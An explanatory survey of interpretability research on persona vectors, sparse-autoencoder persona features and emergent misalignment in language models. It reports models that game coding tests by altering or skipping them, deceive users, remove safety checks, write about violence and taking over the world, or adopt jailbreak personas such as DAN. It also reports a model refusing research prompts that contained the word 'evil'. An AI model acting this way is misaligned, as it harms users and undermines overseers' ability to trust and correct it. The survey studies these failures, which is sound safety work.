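# Persona vectors and trait features as evidence of characters inside language models

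## Trait directions, persona features and steering

A trait direction, or persona vector, is a direction in a language model's internal activity that tracks a trait such as malice, sycophancy or humour. Researchers find it by comparing the model's activity when it writes responses that show the trait with its activity when it writes responses that do not. Adding the direction to the model's activity as it writes usually strengthens the trait in the text, and subtracting it usually weakens the trait. Another method, the sparse autoencoder, produces directions without anyone naming a trait first. Researchers call some of these directions persona features because they appear to go with a type of character.

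The names "persona vector" and "persona feature" both suggest that there is a persona inside the model, but researchers disagree about that. A direction for malice could be part of the model's representation of a malicious character. It could also control tone and wording, mark where whichever character is speaking falls on a scale from kind to cruel, or be a by-product of training that can be explained without a character.

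### From text prediction to the Assistant

In pre-training, the first phase of training, language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large collection of books, articles, code and forum conversations. Much of this text consists of what particular people and invented characters said, and what they say next often depends on what they know and want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a short story completed by a model that had only been pre-trained. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that writing this requires modeling both characters' beliefs and desires. This is an inference from the difficulty of the task, and does not by itself identify anything inside the model that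 represents David.

Before post-training, a model will continue a politician's speech or a quarrel between strangers, depending on the text it receives. Post-training gives it a default character. Developers lay out the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", then adjust the model so that the Assistant's replies are helpful, honest and harmless. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), this can involve training on selected conversations, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and training against a written specification of good behaviour. The model can still play other characters, and an instruction to answer as a pirate is often enough to make it do so.

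### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write the work of one layer as two additions, which look like this if one leaves out some rescaling steps:

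h_mid = h + attention(h)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

Here h is the list as it enters the layer. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token separately. Researchers call the values at a given point the model's activations.

A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern of raising some numbers and lowering others in fixed proportions. Because layers add to the residual stream rather than overwrite it, a vector that a researcher inserts at a middle layer stays in the sum that later layers receive, unless one of them cancels it.

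### How researchers extract a trait direction

Chen and colleagues introduced the term "persona vectors" in 2025, along with a method that later papers have reused with small changes. The method applies an older technique, the difference in means. The steps for the trait "evil" are as follows.

1. Researchers write five pairs of opposed system prompts. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation. One of the evil prompts that Izawa and colleagues reprint includes the instruction "Show malice in your answers", and its partner asks for ethical, helpful responses.
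2. They put 20 questions to the model under each of the ten prompts, which gives 200 responses. The questions leave room for the trait to appear. One that Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, use for evil asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
3. A second language model, the judge, scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, kept responses to the trait prompts only if they scored above 50, and responses to the opposite prompts only if they scored below 50. The version in *Persona Matters* (2026) also demands a score of at least 50 for coherence.
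4. For each response that survives, they record the residual stream at every layer and average it over the tokens of the response.
5. They average these vectors over all the trait responses, do the same for the opposite responses, and subtract the second average from the first.

In symbols, at a given layer,

v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x)

where D⁺ is the set of trait responses, D⁻ the set of opposite responses, and h(x) the average activation over the tokens of response x. The first sum runs over D⁺ and the second over D⁻.

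The subtraction is meant to remove what the two sets of responses have in common. Both sets answer the same questions, so most of the information about subject matter and grammar in their activations should cancel. Any differences between the sets remain, whether or not the researchers intended them. The evil prompts specify an aim (to harm people), a feeling (satisfaction at their pain), a method (deception) and a manner (malice), and they also describe the model as an evil assistant. The resulting direction could represent any of these, along with the vocabulary that tends to accompany them.

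This kind of contamination can be large. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built some directions from plain task instructions, such as to flip as many cards as possible in a gambling game. When they removed the parts of those directions that matched surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, the directions kept only 32% of their effect on the model's play. These were not trait directions, but they were also built from contrasting prompts.

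The recipe also requires the model to comply with the prompts. Zeng and colleagues tried to elicit evil responses from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, but it refused whenever the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, which left D⁺ empty. They instead took the direction from a fine-tuned variant of the model.

Lu and colleagues used a similar method to obtain role vectors. For each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester or ghost, they had a model answer 240 questions under five system prompts and averaged its activations over the responses in which the judge found the role. They used this average as the role vector, without subtracting an average for an opposite role. From these vectors they derived the Assistant Axis, a direction that measures how close the current character is to the default Assistant.

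### Steering, monitoring and a worked example

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. A positive α steers towards the trait and a negative α steers away from it. Izawa and colleagues add the scaled vector at one layer, for every token of the response.

Monitoring uses the same vector to take a reading and leaves the model alone. The reading is the projection of an activation h onto v, which is the length of the part of h that lies along v:

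s = (h · v) / ‖v‖

The dot product h · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. A third operation, projecting out, removes the part of h that lies along v by replacing h with h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v.

A toy model with three numbers in its residual stream shows the arithmetic. Let the average over the trait responses be (2, 1, 0) and the average over the opposite responses (0, 1, 1). Then

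v = (2, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 1) = (2, 0, −1)

The middle number was the same in both sets and has dropped out. The length of v is √5, or about 2.24. Now take an activation h = (1, 1, 1) from some new conversation. Its dot product with v is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, so its projection is 1/2.24, about 0.45. Steering with α = 0.5 gives

h′ = (1, 1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0, −1) = (2, 1, 0.5)

The dot product is now 4 + 0 − 0.5 = 3.5, and the projection is about 1.57. Projecting v out of the original h would instead give (0.6, 1, 1.2), whose projection on v is zero.

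Steering with strength α always raises the projection by α‖v‖, here about 1.12, whatever h was, so the rise from 0.45 to 1.57 is not a finding about the model. Researchers have to test whether the text changes too, usually by giving the steered responses to the judge.

Steering often changes the text a model produces, though the results vary by trait. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits on two open models and sorted the traits by how they responded. In Qwen3-8B, 28 were steerable, so the model showed little of the trait at first and more of it under steering. Another 24 were already strong without steering and changed little, including all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable and 29 were already strong. Steering increased hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy the most.

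Strong steering also damages the text. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence fell as the steering strength α grew, and fell faster when they amplified an extreme persona than when they suppressed one. Standard tests can fail to detect this damage. Scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the writing was incoherent, so papers on steering tend to report a coherence score alongside the trait score.

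Karny and colleagues used projections for monitoring, to forecast a chatbot's personality from its system prompt before anyone had talked to it. To check the scores, they had another model write prompts that asked for a trait at five levels. The requested level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variance in the projections for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination. This check compares the projections with what the prompts requested, not with how the chatbot then behaved, so it is better evidence that the empathy projection reflects how much empathy a prompt requests than that it predicts empathetic conversation.

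### Sparse autoencoders and their features

To find a trait direction, researchers pick a trait and then look for its direction, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds directions first and researchers then work out what they represent. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, which it learns during training. The method is based on the idea that a language model represents concepts as directions, and fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular to one another.

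Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's mid-sized production model. For an activation x, the first half of the autoencoder computes a strength for each entry i in the dictionary:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

ReLU turns negative values into zero, so an entry is either off or active to some positive degree. The second half rebuilds the activation from the active entries:

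x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Each d_i is a direction in the residual stream, and the entry as a whole is a feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On a typical token fewer than 300 were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to a third that the dictionary did not capture.

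Features come out of training numbered but unlabelled, so researchers read the passages of text that activate each one most strongly and propose a label. Templeton and colleagues then checked specificity, meaning whether the concept is present in the text when the feature is active, by having Claude 3 Opus rate it on a scale from 0 to 3. They also checked influence, meaning whether changing the feature's strength produces behaviour that fits the label. One feature they checked this way responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. They also found features for sycophancy, deception and power-seeking, but warned readers not to make too much of the mere existence of these features, since a model can know about lies without telling them.

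In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values, so that those parts could learn little or nothing. These autoencoders did about as well as normal ones on the usual tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits of the model's behaviour. The researchers also tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features built in, and three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those features. A clear label and a matching effect under steering are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a feature is a unit the model itself uses.

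### Emergent misalignment

Much of the interest in these directions comes from a 2025 result by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 requests for computer code paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and wrote about harming people and taking over the world. The training examples contained nothing of that kind. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

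In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, one on secure code and one on insecure code, and had both complete a sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal of trust. The copy trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the other wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun" and went on to describe a killing.

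The effect is real but inconsistent. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that the original study found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions selected for interesting answers, but 6% on the 48 questions it had preregistered. Training data other than insecure code can also trigger the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got similarly broad misbehaviour from GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance.

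Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then used a sparse autoencoder to look for what had changed inside the model. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning, and steered with each. They kept the ten that most strongly produced misalignment in the original model. These ten could also suppress misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers read the texts on which the ten features were most active, and named the most effective feature "toxic persona".

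### What successful steering leaves open

The dispute about characters is over what a direction represents, and successful steering shows only that the direction affects behaviour.

One reason is that many different directions have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, because of how activations feed into outputs, many changes to an activation leave the output the same. Adding any of these changes to a working vector gives another vector that works equally well. In the toy model, suppose the later layers respond only to the first of the three numbers. Then (2, 0, −1), (2, 0, 0) and (2, 5, 3) all steer identically, although they point in quite different directions. An experiment that measures only the output cannot show which of them, if any, the model uses for the trait.

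The extraction recipe narrows the choice of v because it computes v from activations that the model produced on its own. But v is a difference between two averages, so the steered activation may not resemble any that the model reaches without steering. The test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) is whether an effective vector recreates an activation that the model naturally computes and continues from, which a changed answer alone does not show.

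A direction can affect some kinds of behaviour and not others. Kocielnik and colleagues steered four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with directions built from descriptions of a risk-taking person, including one direction made with the persona-vector method. They measured the models' answers to personality and risk questionnaires, and their choices in a card game and a balloon game where going further for a reward risks losing it. The steered models described themselves as bolder, with questionnaire answers changing in 31 of 40 combinations of direction, model and questionnaire, but their play in the games changed in none of 40. The study covers a single trait in fairly small models, but it shows that a direction can change a model's self-description without changing its choices, which is a problem for the view that such a direction is the character itself.

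The word "represent" is also ambiguous. *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes several levels of representation. At the weakest, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not the system uses that information. By that standard, almost any trait direction that works for monitoring represents its trait, which leaves nothing to dispute. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that machine learning uses the term so liberally that it explains little. It defends a stricter sense, in which a system forms internal stand-ins for things and uses them to decide what to do. This stricter sense, which doesn't require consciousness, is the one that matters for the question of characters, and it distinguishes three things.

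Suppose a user asks a model for a scene in which a countess has poisoned her nephew's wine to get his inheritance. When the nephew says it tastes odd, the model has her reply, "An old vintage, dear boy. Do finish it, I should so hate to see it wasted."

A *style control* is an internal variable that changes tone, register or wording without representing anyone. In the countess's reply, it might produce the "dear boy" and the silky politeness. If a researcher turned it up while the model was answering a question about train times, that answer would become silky and polite too, without the model representing a schemer. Turning it down during the scene would leave the countess still urging her nephew to drink, but in plainer words.

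A *speaker attribute* is a property the model assigns to whoever is speaking, in this case something like "this speaker is malicious". It affects what the speaker does as well as how she sounds, so it could lead to a curt reply or a cheerful one, as long as the reply did harm. The same attribute would also apply to a forum troll or a corrupt sheriff, and it contains nothing specific to her, such as wine or inheritances.

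A *represented agent* is an internal structure that stands for a particular speaker with beliefs, aims and traits, and that the model uses to compute that speaker's varied behaviour. Suppose a model is writing dialogue for a countess who has poisoned her nephew's wine. The structure would include her knowledge of the poison, her belief that her nephew doesn't know about it, and her desire for his money. The model would use the same structure to work out what she does in new situations. If the nephew mentioned that he had swapped their glasses, her beliefs would change, and so would her next line and her willingness to drink the wine.

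A speaker attribute could be one part of a represented agent, and either could set a style control, so finding one of the three in a model does not rule out the others. The usual measurement, in which a judge scores replies for a trait, cannot distinguish them because the judge receives only the question and the answer. It will give the countess's sinister reply a high score for evil whichever of the three a researcher has found.

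## The view that the feature represents a character

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that some of these directions represent characters. On their view, a language model learns to play many kinds of character during pre-training, and fine-tuning on bad advice brings out the malicious ones. A character who gives dangerous medical advice on purpose would probably recommend fraud too, which would explain why training on one narrow subject can change a model's behaviour on others.

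The main example is GPT-4o's toxic persona feature, which Wang and colleagues label #10. They interpret it as "a simulated character with consistent traits" and contrast this with a feature that directly represents one trait.

### Comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, which had only been through pre-training. They chose it because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training. Only 64 features could be active on any one token.

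They then fine-tuned nine copies of GPT-4o, one on insecure code and the others on obviously wrong answers about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics or science. They ran the original model and the nine copies on 44 prompts, including one about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They numbered the features by how much their average activity had risen, so #10 had the tenth-largest rise.

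A feature can become more active without affecting the answers, which is why the researchers went on to steer with the top 1,000. They began with a single strength for all of them, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation at that layer. They kept the 40 features that produced the most misaligned answers and tried each of those at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. For each feature they used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. A grading model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. These are the ten features that raised the score most:

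| Feature | Label | Text that activates it most |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satirical bad advice that encourages reckless or unethical schemes |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic tone in reported speech |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic question-and-answer exchanges |
| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
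| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many franchises |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration | Text of mixed genres |
| #249 | Understatement | Fiction that plays down the importance of events |
| #269 | Scathing review | Snarky reviews of entertainment and other experiences |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective first-person prose and dialogue |

Six of the ten features have some connection to sarcasm, and three of the others to storytelling. Wang and colleagues call #89, #31 and #55 "sarcastic persona" features because, in chat data, all three are most active on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant and on the replies that follow. But some of these instructions specify only a tone. Two of the conversations that activate #31 most strongly begin with requests for long sarcastic articles, one about GPT-3 and the other about SWOT analysis, a business planning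 exercise. A feature that controlled only sarcastic style would also be active in these conversations.

Many of the ten features stay active over long passages, and they often peak on words with no obvious connection to their labels. This counts against the idea that they detect particular words. They could represent the speaker, who stays the same from one sentence to the next, but they could also represent genre or tone.

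### What activates the toxic persona feature

The evidence that #10 represents a character comes mainly from the text that activates it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives three examples from a large collection of internet text. In a wartime transcript, a German fighter pilot laughs with a corporal about firing on mansions and a crowd in a market square. In a fan fiction story, a young woman plots to trap a wizard into marrying her. In another story, a man boasts about a four-step system for seducing any woman he meets.

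These three passages share very little vocabulary. The fan-fiction plotter talks about old marriage laws and doesn't threaten anyone, so we wouldn't expect a feature that detected violent language to be active there. In all three passages, though, the surrounding text has shown the speaker to be morally dubious.

Other examples fit this description less well. One passage that Wang and colleagues reprint, a news report about an Australian award for sexist remarks, quotes an offensive slogan but is not narrated by a villain. In chat data, the feature is also active on passages that users flagged as offensive. When the researchers compared the feature's direction with those for individual output words, the closest matches included "killing", "attackers" and "executions". The feature therefore has some connection to offensive and violent content as well as to the people who produce it.

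Wang and colleagues also tested the feature on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its rules. Some jailbreaks assign the model a persona, such as a career counsellor who ignores ethics and the law. Others give an excuse, such as historical research. The researchers collected 15,000 jailbreaks and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and used another model, o3-mini, to identify the jailbreaks that assigned a persona. In random pairs, the peak activity of #10 was higher on a persona jailbreak than on an ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and higher than on a jailbreak without a persona 93% of the time.

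The comparison with other jailbreaks is more informative because all the prompts in it try to get the model to misbehave. This comparison suggests that #10 depends on more than whether a request is forbidden. However, o3-mini was told to look for an "atypical and transgressive" persona described in detail, and the comparison groups contained no harmless personas described in as much detail, such as a pirate or a kindly grandmother. The test therefore shows that #10 is active when a prompt describes a bad character, but not whether it represents the character or only the badness.

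The variety of speakers also makes it hard to regard #10 as a represented agent by itself. The pilot, the plotter and the seducer have different beliefs and desires, and a feature that is active for all three can't contain what is specific to any of them. It could still be part of the model's representation of each. On this evidence, #10 looks more like an attribute of speakers, such as "this speaker is a bad person", than a representation of a particular bad person.

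### How the feature relates to misaligned behaviour

Steering the original GPT-4o with #10 produces answers in the style of a comically evil character. When asked to name one wish, the steered model named unlimited control over everyone's lives. When asked to design a religion, it described one based on power over others and ritual sacrifice. The answers to these different questions express much the same desire for control, as one would expect if a single character were answering.

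According to OpenAI, steering in the opposite direction almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal information. Something besides feature #10 must therefore contribute to the legal model's misbehaviour. OpenAI also describes steering as a "blunt instrument", because answers sometimes became incoherent or stopped abruptly at the strengths needed to produce misalignment.

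The feature's activity also distinguishes misaligned models from aligned ones. Among the models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on advice and code written by GPT-4o, #10's activity rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. For the features that steer misalignment best, activity on a single prompt often distinguished the two groups. The perfect separation on #10 is less surprising because nine of the misaligned models had helped determine which features the researchers selected. It is still useful evidence that fine-tuning on quite different subjects raises the same feature.

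To see how early #10 rises, the researchers fine-tuned more models on 6,000 examples each, varying the proportion of bad data. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data with subtly wrong health advice and at 75% with insecure code. #10's activity had already risen substantially at 5%, where the misalignment score was still zero. A character that is present but still too weak to affect the answers would explain this, but so would any continuous internal variable that has to pass a threshold before the grader counts an answer as misaligned.

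The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on coding tasks by altering or skipping the tests. This model scored zero on the 44 misalignment prompts, but in other evaluations it was more likely to deceive users and remove safety checks.

By contrast, #10 was not very active in models fine-tuned on answers written by people, even though some of those models also gave answers that the grader counted as misaligned. One, trained on ordinary Python functions, suggested that a user with a trespassing neighbour should urinate on the lawn every morning to assert dominance. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment, because the answers appeared alongside much incoherent text and flawed human data produced only slightly more of them than good human data. If they are right, #10 is specific to emergent misalignment.

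Misalignment was also easy to reverse. The researchers further trained the model from the 6,000 insecure code examples on secure code, and after 120 examples its misalignment had almost disappeared. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%. On the character view, the original training had changed which character the model was playing without building a new one, so a little evidence of good character was enough to change it back. But the quick recovery shows only that the change was shallow, and a small shift in a style control would be just as easy to undo.

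After training on health advice, too, feature #10 became less active but stayed above its original level. The model largely stopped expressing malice, but it was still more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code. The malice had developed from this habit of writing insecure code.

### Personas in the reasoning of o3-mini

More direct evidence comes from o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Wang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice about health, law or cars. They gave the same training to a version of o3-mini that had not learned to refuse harmful requests. Both became misaligned, the second more strongly.

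Before this training, the model often referred to its role as ChatGPT in its reasoning. Afterwards, it sometimes named a different character. When asked about men and women, it planned to answer with a "bad boy persona" and then gave a sexist answer. Elsewhere it mentioned "AntiGPT", an "edgy persona" and DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known jailbreak character. Models rewarded for wrong advice mentioned such personas on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice.

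The grader scored the answers for inaccuracy or insecurity, and its instructions did not call for a persona. In the earlier experiments, GPT-4o wrote the wrong answers on instruction, and those answers could have carried traces of a character it adopted while writing them. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores, which carry much less information than written answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that general misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

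The written reasoning doesn't settle what that representation is. A model that has read many jailbreaks could have learned that the name DAN tends to come before unrestricted answers, and could use the name to produce such answers without representing anything about DAN's beliefs or aims. The examples do show that the model can connect its new behaviour in writing to a type of character, which a feature that controlled only tone would not explain.

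### The assistant persona feature

If fine-tuning brings out a bad character, it should also weaken the default one. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Tom Dupré la Tour (2025) looked for signs of this by reversing the earlier search. He took the 1,000 features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice and tested whether strengthening each one would make the misaligned models behave well again.

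Several features reduced misalignment. The most effective was the one whose activity had fallen furthest, which he numbered #-1 and called the "assistant persona" feature. When he restored it by steering, misalignment and incoherence both fell below 1% in all the misaligned models. Every other feature that reduced misalignment made the answers less coherent.

In web documents, #-1 is most active on instructional and explanatory writing. In conversations, it peaks on the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is more active than any other feature in the dictionary. It is also slightly active on the name "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and on the word "you" in a user's message. When Dupré la Tour had the model answer the same questions in the assistant's turn and in the user's turn, #-1 ranked ninth among the features that were more active in the assistant's turn.

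The peak on the marker is good evidence that the feature is related to who is speaking. The assistant has not written anything at that point, so there is no explanatory prose for the feature to detect. The model could, however, be preparing to write in a certain style. Dupré la Tour himself describes the web documents as reminiscent of ChatGPT's default tone. Answers steered towards the feature were clear, neutral and practical, while answers steered away from it were creative, abstract and whimsical. These are differences in style, and a whimsical answer can be as honest and kind as a practical one.

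Of the other nine features that restored good behaviour, four relate to giving advice and two to the answers in question-and-answer text, which suits the role of a helpful assistant. The remaining three are most active on sad news, on quotations in official announcements and on legal or financial documents. Those three have no obvious character in common, although all three kinds of text tend to be serious, and seriousness might be enough to counteract a sarcastic model.

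Dupré la Tour also found that steering with #10 and the other misaligned persona features can both cause and suppress misalignment. Strengthening many of the best assistant features repairs a misaligned model, but weakening them in a normal model produces little misalignment. He therefore describes the misaligned persona features as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protective.

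On the character view, the asymmetry makes sense because strengthening a malicious character determines what replaces the default Assistant, while weakening the Assistant leaves the replacement open. Most of the possible replacements are not malicious. Dupré la Tour speculates that the same two steps, suppressing the default persona and activating another, occur whenever training gives a model a new persona. He had tested only misaligned models, so it was unknown whether a model trained to be a harmless pirate would also lose activity in #-1.

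### The persona selection model

The theory behind this view predates these experiments. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, who have stated it most fully, call it the persona selection model. According to this theory, a language model learns a distribution over personas during pre-training, meaning a range of possible characters with a probability for each. The distribution includes different hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example then serves as evidence. If the model learns to give output y in reply to input x, characters who would have said y become more probable and others less probable.

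In symbols, for a character c,

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) × P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of the character before the training example, and P(y | x, c) is the probability that this character would reply to x with y. The result is still a distribution, and what the model reads in a conversation can change it further. The theory therefore doesn't require the Assistant to be exactly the same character every time.

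Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect post-training to reuse characters in this way. First, developers want behaviour that a person in the training text could have shown, such as answering questions knowledgeably and politely. Second, neural networks probably tend to adapt mechanisms they already have. They compare this to evolution adapting the forelimbs of vertebrates into wings, flippers and arms.

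They also cite feature #10 as evidence. Wang and colleagues found it with an autoencoder trained on the base model, where it was active on quotations from dubious characters, so fine-tuning seems to have used a representation that already existed. Marks and colleagues caution that representations from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than those a model acquires later. If so, researchers will find more of the reused representations, and the evidence will look more favourable to the theory than it should.

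The persona selection model does not claim that the Assistant's character explains everything a model does. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, and cut the text off just before the result. Heads meant calculating a dice probability, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it generally gave a higher probability to the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers, while its base model gave the two outcomes nearly equal probabilities.

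The model was completing the user's words. If the preference were only part of a representation of the Assistant, it should have affected the Assistant's lines but not the user's coin flip. The model might instead be writing a story that favours the Assistant, or post-training might have created a preference that applies regardless of who is speaking. Marks and colleagues do not think the result shows which explanation of this kind is correct.

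### Why bad data might favour a whole character

The persona selection model explains emergent misalignment in terms of the kind of person who would have written the training data. OpenAI recommends predicting the effects of training in the same way, starting with the question "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on". Marks and colleagues suggest that someone who adds unrequested security flaws to code might be malicious, a saboteur of users or generally sarcastic. These traits affect behaviour well beyond programming.

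A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper objected that most people who write insecure code are poorly trained and mean no harm. If models trained on such code had stayed friendly, supporters of the theory could have said it predicted this too, since the training data would have pointed to a careless programmer. A result gives little support to an explanation that would also have fit the opposite result, and the commenter asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

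A calculation with invented numbers shows how the theory can deal with the large number of careless programmers. Suppose that before training the model gives a 98% probability to an honest and competent character, 1.9% to a careless one and 0.1% to a malicious one. Suppose also that they would leave a security flaw in a given piece of code with probabilities of 1%, 30% and 90%. After one insecure example, multiplying and rescaling gives

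- honest and competent: 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, or 60%
- careless: 0.019 × 0.30 = 0.0057, or 35%
- malicious: 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.0009, or 5%

Carelessness is still much more likely than malice, but after five insecure examples in a row, the malicious character is about 93% likely and the careless one about 7%. A careless programmer gets some things right by accident, so an unbroken series of flaws is evidence of intent.

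Marks based his reply to the commenter on the training data, in which each example asks the model to fill in a few missing lines and those lines always contain a vulnerability. By his estimate, about a sixth of the examples give every user of a computer full access to a file when nobody has asked for it. He also argued that malice only has to become more common than it was in the original model, and does not have to become the most likely explanation.

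A fourth character, who always writes insecure code but is otherwise kind, would predict the data better than the malicious one. To explain why the model settles on malice, the theory has to assume that this fourth character was very improbable before fine-tuning, presumably because the training text contains few people like that. The calculation also implies that the malicious character would be almost certain after 6,000 examples, yet the original insecure-code model gave misaligned answers to only a minority of questions. A malicious character need not be malicious in every reply, which accounts for some of the difference. Marks and colleagues also think the evidence doesn't fully support the strict version of the theory, in which fine-tuning only updates the probabilities of characters.

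Marks and colleagues cite two other experiments that are harder to explain after the fact in either direction. In one, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. For example, it said that the United States had 38 states. The commenter accepted that this result would be difficult to reconcile with the opposite prediction. It is also hard to explain with a style control, because the number of states a speaker gives depends on what the speaker believes.

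In the other experiment, researchers trained models on the same insecure code but changed the user's messages to ask for it explicitly. The models did not become broadly misaligned. According to the persona selection model, this is because an honest and obliging programmer would also write insecure code on request, so the examples are no longer evidence of malice. The result is a problem for any account in which insecure code has a harmful effect regardless of context, but less of a problem for one in which the model simply learns to write insecure code when asked.

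Wang and colleagues describe a mechanism that could produce the same outcome without explicit reasoning about authors. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the training text. If activating a character makes the bad advice in that text more probable, it reduces the loss, so training will strengthen that character along with all of its other behaviour. To check this, the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with #10. Its loss fell on every training set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice.

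This shows that strengthening feature #10 is one way for the model to fit bad data, so training would tend to strengthen it. The test is weak evidence of what #10 represents, because any feature that made bad advice more probable would pass it, including one for a reckless tone.

### Whether one character fits the behaviour

If a single toxic character were responsible for emergent misalignment, steering with #10 should reproduce the behaviour of the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues tested this with 179 prompts covering several kinds of misbehaviour. They used the results to build a misalignment profile for each model, which records how often it recommends illegal acts, makes factual errors, gives absurd answers and so on. They built the same kind of profile for the original GPT-4o steered with each feature.

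Steering with #10 produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with the sarcasm feature #31 did increase factual errors. The single-character explanation does not easily account for the #10 result, because most of the fine-tuning data consisted of false statements about subjects such as medicine and law, and the character is supposed to have enabled the model to learn this data. In a separate test, however, steering with #10 made the model more willing to invent answers about events after its training data ended, so whether #10 leads to false answers may depend on the kind of question.

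None of the fine-tuned models had a profile that matched any single feature. Their profiles also differed from one another:

- Models trained on insecure code were less misaligned overall and gave fewer incorrect answers than those trained on bad advice. They were more likely to mention a desire for control or to suggest violations of privacy.
- Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, and the sarcasm features #31 and #55 were more active in them.
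- Models trained on subtly wrong advice recommended fewer illegal acts, and the understatement feature #249 was more active in them.

Some of these differences make sense as differences of character. Obviously wrong advice, such as never to see a doctor, reads like a joke, and the models trained on it behaved more like jokers. Feature #55 also produces absurd answers most readily under steering, so its activity gives some indication of how a model will behave. Wang and colleagues had only one training run per dataset for this comparison, and they say they have a limited understanding of how features relate to behaviour.

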